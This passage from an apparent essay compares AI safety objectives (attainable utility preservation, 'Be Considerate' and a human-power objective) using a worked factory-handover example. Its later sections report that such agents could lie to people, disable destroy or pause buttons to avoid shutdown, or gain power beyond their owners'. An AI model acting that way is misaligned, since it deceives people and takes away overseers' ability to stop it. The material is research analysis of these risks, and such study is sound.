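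Shah was happier with AUP because of approval but didn't think approval settled the matter. He worried that almost any action might make people slightly more likely to switch the agent off, in which case the agent could do nothing. Turner conceded that this might be true and wasn't sure whether it was a flaw. Shah also argued that the more AUP relies on approval, the less independent of values it is. Turner answered that the designer doesn't have to supply any values. Both points hold, because the values come from whoever can switch the agent off.

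### Rewarding the agent for what others can do next

Other researchers have put people's prospects into the reward directly. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, considered an agent that finishes its task before other agents begin theirs, which is also the order of events in a handover. At the last step, the agent receives its ordinary reward $r_1$ plus a share of what the others can expect from the final state s′:

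$$r(s,a,s')=\alpha_1\,r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_{V}P(V)\,V(s')$$

Each V is a value function, which gives the total future reward that someone can expect from a state, and P(V) is its probability. Different V's can represent different people or different goals that one person might have. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weight the agent's own task and other people's prospects, respectively, and setting either to 0 makes the agent ignore the corresponding term.

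This formula rewards an agent for leaving behind a factory that people can use. The paper's test world contains such a factory, with a single key that agents can store in only two places. An agent that took the key away would lower V(s′) for anyone who needed the factory next.

The basic formula rewards the agent for helping others. A second version replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and its value at the start, so the agent loses reward for harming others but gains none for helping them. This avoids Shah's objection, because the agent loses no reward for a delivery that makes everyone better off. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues admit that the agent might still cause harm and then do just enough good to make up for it. Other versions use the worst possible V or the expected return of the worst-off person.

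Counting people's prospects only at the end gives the agent a reason never to finish if it expects a bad score there. A builder that foresaw trouble after the handover could keep painting the walls. The paper proves that the best policy always finishes if there is no discounting, every step of the task has a negative reward, and some policy is certain to finish. A designer could meet the second condition by penalizing the agent for each step.

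### Counting the goals a person can reach

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham go further and drop the task reward. They describe a robot whose only objective is to increase people's power. The robot estimates how well each person could achieve many possible goals, without trying to learn what anyone actually wants.

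Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar objective from a list of axioms. For each person h and goal g, they calculate $C_h^g(s)$, the chance that h would achieve g from state s, with a discount for delay. A person's power in bits is

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Someone who can achieve any one of eight goals for certain has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. The parameter ζ must be above 1 so that reliably achievable goals count more than unreliable ones. At ζ = 2, the paper's preferred value, two goals that are certain to succeed give one bit, while four goals that each succeed half the time give zero bits.

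The next formula combines everyone's power:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

ξ sets the aversion to inequality. Suppose several people each have one bit, the choice between two options. At ξ = 1, taking that choice from one of them outweighs any gain for one other person. At ξ = 2, it outweighs any combined gain for three others. A final quantity, L, combines P over all future moments and possible outcomes, and favours steady, predictable power. The robot usually picks actions with a high L but doesn't always pick the highest, because the formula will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power.

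In a handover, such a robot would tend to share resources equally. It might ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, and in one small model with a human error rate of 10%, it asks once. It would also avoid giving the owners too many options, which would reduce the power of people who choose imperfectly.

The robot would also make binding commitments about its own behaviour, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. A binding promise never to use an old password removes one of the robot's available actions. AUP and the human-power objective therefore both give an agent a reason to close the access channel. Under AUP, the reason is that the agent loses an ability, while under the human-power objective it is that the owners can be certain the agent won't use the channel.

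The only experimental evidence for this approach is a 2025 gridworld in which a locked door stood between a person and a goal that the robot didn't know. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The world had one person, one robot and no property to transfer. The 2026 paper adds proofs and worked examples but no experiment, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the approach.

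### One factory and one owner

Now suppose the agent gives the factory to a single owner, the town's miller. The calculation below applies these papers' formulas to the ten townspeople, but it does not appear in any of the papers. At the start, each townsperson can reach four situations for certain, which is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. With no discounting and ξ = 1, P starts at −log₂(10/4), or −1.32 bits.

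If the miller uses the factory only for herself, she can reach eight situations, which gives her 3 bits, while her nine neighbours stay at 2. The sum inside the logarithm falls from 2.5 to 2.375, so P rises by 0.07 bits. If she makes all four products for everyone, each person has 3 bits and P rises by a full bit. If she uses her new position to restrict each neighbour to two situations, P falls by 0.89 bits.

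The table also shows the change in the ten people's total attainable utility per step, which the basic formula in *Be Considerate* would reward if it weighted everyone equally. The table assumes that the agent's own four situations stay the same throughout.

| What happens | AUP penalty, to multiply by λ | Change in total attainable utility | Change in human power P (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps the factory and makes nothing for the town | 0.111 | 0 | 0 |
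| Closed handover, the miller serves only herself | 0 | +0.089 | +0.07 |
| Closed handover, the miller squeezes her neighbours | 0 | −1.111 | −0.89 |
| Closed handover, the miller serves all ten people | 0 | +0.889 | +1.00 |
| Handover, the miller serves everyone free, including the agent | 0.111 | +0.889 | +1.00 |
| The agent keeps the factory and serves all ten people | 0.111 | +0.889 | +1.00 |

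AUP scores all three closed handovers at zero, although one of them is the worst outcome in the table for the town. It also penalizes the agent more for choosing a generous miller, who fills anyone's order, than for choosing a grasping one who shuts the agent out. The penalty therefore favors the worse owner, though at λ = 0.67 the difference is only 0.074, and a modest task reward for a good outcome would outweigh it.

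The human measures have the opposite gap. They give the same score whether the agent or the miller keeps the factory and serves the town. An agent that pursued either measure would have no reason to hand the factory to the miller, and might keep it if it ran the machines better than she could.

Heitzig and Potham suggest partly remedying people's dependence on the robot by making it assume that it may break down. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent is out of action when somebody needs the factory, and the miller could have run it without the agent. At ζ = 2, each person then has 2.86 bits instead of 3, and the gain in P drops from 1.00 to 0.86, which makes the handover the better choice. The same assumption would discourage an agent from making the owners rely on its advice.

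The two human measures also disagree with each other. Suppose the factory is so versatile that the miller can reach 100 situations, while one neighbour drops from four to two. The miller's attainable utility rises by 0.190 and the neighbour's falls by 0.133, so the total rises, but P falls slightly. At ξ = 1, P would fall however many situations the factory gave the miller. The designer has to decide which answer is right, and Heitzig and Potham call parameters such as ξ normative. This supports Shah's suspicion that a measure needs to include somebody's values to tell a good owner from a bad one.

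Both human measures also require a forecast of what the miller will do, whereas AUP only requires a forecast of how her choices affect the agent. If the robot's model of people is too optimistic, the robot will hand her the factory and record a gain in human power while she exploits her neighbours. Heitzig and Potham list such "wishful thinking" among the faults that independent testers should look for.

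### Side effects of pursuing human power

An agent that maximizes people's power may do things to them that they wouldn't choose, such as misleading them about one another. Suppose the miller's neighbours agree to share the cost of repairs, but each will pay only if the others do. If the robot expects the scheme to collapse if the neighbours have accurate beliefs, it could increase everyone's power by telling each neighbour that the rest have already paid. Heitzig and Potham propose subtracting a term for the gap between what people believe about others and what the robot expects, which would discourage such lies.

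The robot may also resist being switched off. The 2026 paper studies a person who has y bits of power with the robot's help and x bits without it. The robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. In most settings it disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help permanently. It leaves the pause button working unless the person is too likely to press it or the help adds too much to the person's power. In a simulation with y = 100 and x = 90, where the risk of destruction wasn't negligible, the robot allowed pausing only if the chance of a press was below about 1 in 11.

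The more useful the robot is, the more reason it has to keep running. AUP counters this incentive by penalizing an agent that blocks an expected shutdown. A real transfer would ease the conflict, because once the miller can run the factory alone, the difference between y and x is smaller, and a robot that pursues her power has less reason to disable the button.

Finally, the robot may gain more power than the people it serves. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a robot that does research and tells a person its findings, some of which only the robot can understand. A codebase that its owners can run but not read would be similar. The owners' power goes up a little and the AI's may go up a lot, but the objective counts only the owners' gain. In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham call it debatable whether this is a problem as long as human power rises too. AUP would count the abilities that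 the agent kept, and it measures that part of the handover best.

A designer could therefore use the two kinds of measure together. The 2026 paper suggests using human power as a constraint on an agent with some other task. The constraint permits an action only if people's expected long-term power is at least as good as it would be if today's level lasted forever. If a designer added that constraint to an AUP penalty, the agent could give the factory to a miller who would serve only herself but not to one it expected to exploit her neighbours, and it would still lose reward for any channel it kept.

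Nobody has tested this combination. The constraint also has a weakness like that of AUP's starting-state baseline. If the town's harbour is silting up and people's power is falling anyway, every action open to the agent, including doing nothing, might break the rule.
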